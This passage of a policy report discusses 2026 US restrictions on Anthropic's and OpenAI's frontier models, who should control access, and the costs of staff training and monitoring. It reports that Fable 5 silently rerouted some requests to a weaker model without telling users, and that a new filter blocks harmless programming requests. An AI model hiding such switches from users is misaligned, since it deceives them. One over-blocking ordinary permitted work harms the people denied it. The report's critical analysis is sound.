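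Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of them.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reached a similar one. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, he found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the government's action had a factual basis, and that it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Stamos also works for an AI security company, and his claim about industry opinion was not based on a survey.

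On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, which had asked for the restriction. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. The company conceded that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools. It accepted a short testing period but said that a government access process should not become "the long-term default".

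Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, credited "significant progress" in talks with the company. Fable stayed offline, although it had more safeguards than Mythos. This fits the logic of verified access, because Mythos went to a few known organisations, while Fable was available to anyone.

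*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the filter would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users lost the model for 18 days and got back a more restrictive version.

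OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 ended in July. The Commerce Department cleared the model, and OpenAI widened the preview worldwide two days before the public release, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the limit. Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) describes it as the first leading American model to go through such a process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many" changes after talking to the government, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government* (2026), so the review may have done more than delay the release.

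### Do gates concentrate power?

The Stimson Center argues that each new access restriction, whatever its effect on security, gives a few companies and officials more control over who benefits from AI. They decide who may use a model and how it handles each request. When Fable 5 launched, for example, Anthropic redirected requests to a weaker model, without telling the user, if they looked like attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, two days after the launch. The company made this correction only because people had learned about the hidden switch.

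A government can also use safety rules to punish a company it dislikes. The June order to Anthropic followed a public dispute over the military use of Claude, and the Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk. This makes it understandable to suspect that the order was punishment, but doesn't prove it. The administration also limited OpenAI's model, which suggests that punishing Anthropic wasn't its only aim, though it sent OpenAI a request rather than an order.

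The Stimson Center points out that other countries now know Washington can withhold American models at will, and that they may choose Chinese ones instead. A restriction meant to protect national security could then reduce American influence over the models the rest of the world uses.

The developer in November suspected Anthropic of wanting regulation that would keep out competitors. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* similarly accuses makers of closed models of lobbying against their open-weight rivals. Blocking a customer's work seems unlikely to make a company money, and in his case it sent him to a rival. But a law that kept models like GLM 5.3 off the market would have left him with no alternative, so a company that proposes such rules deserves more scrutiny than one that restricts only its own product.

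### Criteria, appeals, outside review and end dates

Supporters of access restrictions can accept much of this argument and still want the restrictions, as long as someone limits the power of those who run them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing customers company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic also wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all leading developers.

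Published criteria would have helped in June, when nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic has since proposed to score each one on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it.

Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first point, since older models could do the same work. The proposal gives officials a better basis for action than alarm. But Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and companies should not be the only judges of how badly their own products have failed.

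Appeals are weaker at present. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too. An independent body might correct more mistakes, but it would have to work quickly. Downloadable models catch up with restricted ones within months, so a defender who wins an appeal after half a year gains little.

Some outside review already happens. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined Fable's safeguards before and after the June changes and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the restriction. A court or a body that answers to Congress would be better placed to judge whether the department overreacted.

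End dates would help prevent restrictions from outlasting their purpose. The executive order's 30-day maximum is one example, though it applies to voluntary reviews. If an order like the one of 12 June expired after 30 days unless officials published reasons for renewing it, officials could still act overnight in an emergency, but they could not keep a model offline by doing nothing.

### Company, state, employer or profession

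Shaping use moves many of these decisions to people closer to the work.

| Who decides | A typical decision | What a person can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Whether a security tester may use Mythos | Apply again or use a rival's model |
| State | Whether a developer may release a model, and to whom | Go to court or press for a change in the law |
| Employer | Which tools and data staff may use | Ask a manager or a union |
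| Profession | What counts as responsible testing | Argue the case with colleagues |

A company knows its model best and can act within minutes, but it profits from the customers it admits. A state can weigh the interests of people who will never buy the model. Its citizens can vote its leaders out, but the foreign users targeted by the June order can't. An employer understands the job and the data but has little reason to care about harm to people outside the firm. Members of a profession can recognise good work, but they may protect insiders.

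These roles can overlap. Anthropic accepts membership in FIRST, the association of security response teams, as a credential, so a professional body already influences whom the company admits.

### What shaping use costs

Employers often count only the price of a course and leave out the working time it takes, so training looks cheaper than it is. If 3,000 Pennsylvania employees each spend 67 minutes on the current InnovateUS lessons, they use 3,350 working hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work. In the earlier example of a million users, training cost $10 per person and had to prevent a tenth of careless incidents to pay for itself. At $30 an hour, the time for a 67-minute course alone costs $33.50 per person, so the course would have to prevent about a third of incidents. Embedded phishing training in San Diego prevented less than a tenth of clicks. A ten-minute course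 would take $5 of each person's time and have to prevent only 5% of incidents.

Monitoring staff raises the same privacy problem as monitoring customers. Software that warns an employee before she sends a patient's record to a chatbot has to examine what she types. It can do this on her computer without keeping a copy, or send everything to her manager. Unlike the developer, who could take his work to another provider, an employee usually can't choose another monitoring system without changing jobs.

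Rules can also shift blame onto the person with the least power to prevent a mistake. When an employer makes staff responsible for checking a chatbot's answers, it may give them a short course, leave their deadlines unchanged and discipline whoever misses an invented fact. More than half of the staff in the San Diego trial clicked on at least one fake email, so an employer should expect competent people to make mistakes. If it punishes them, they will be slower to report a leaked password, and the security team will have less time to change it.
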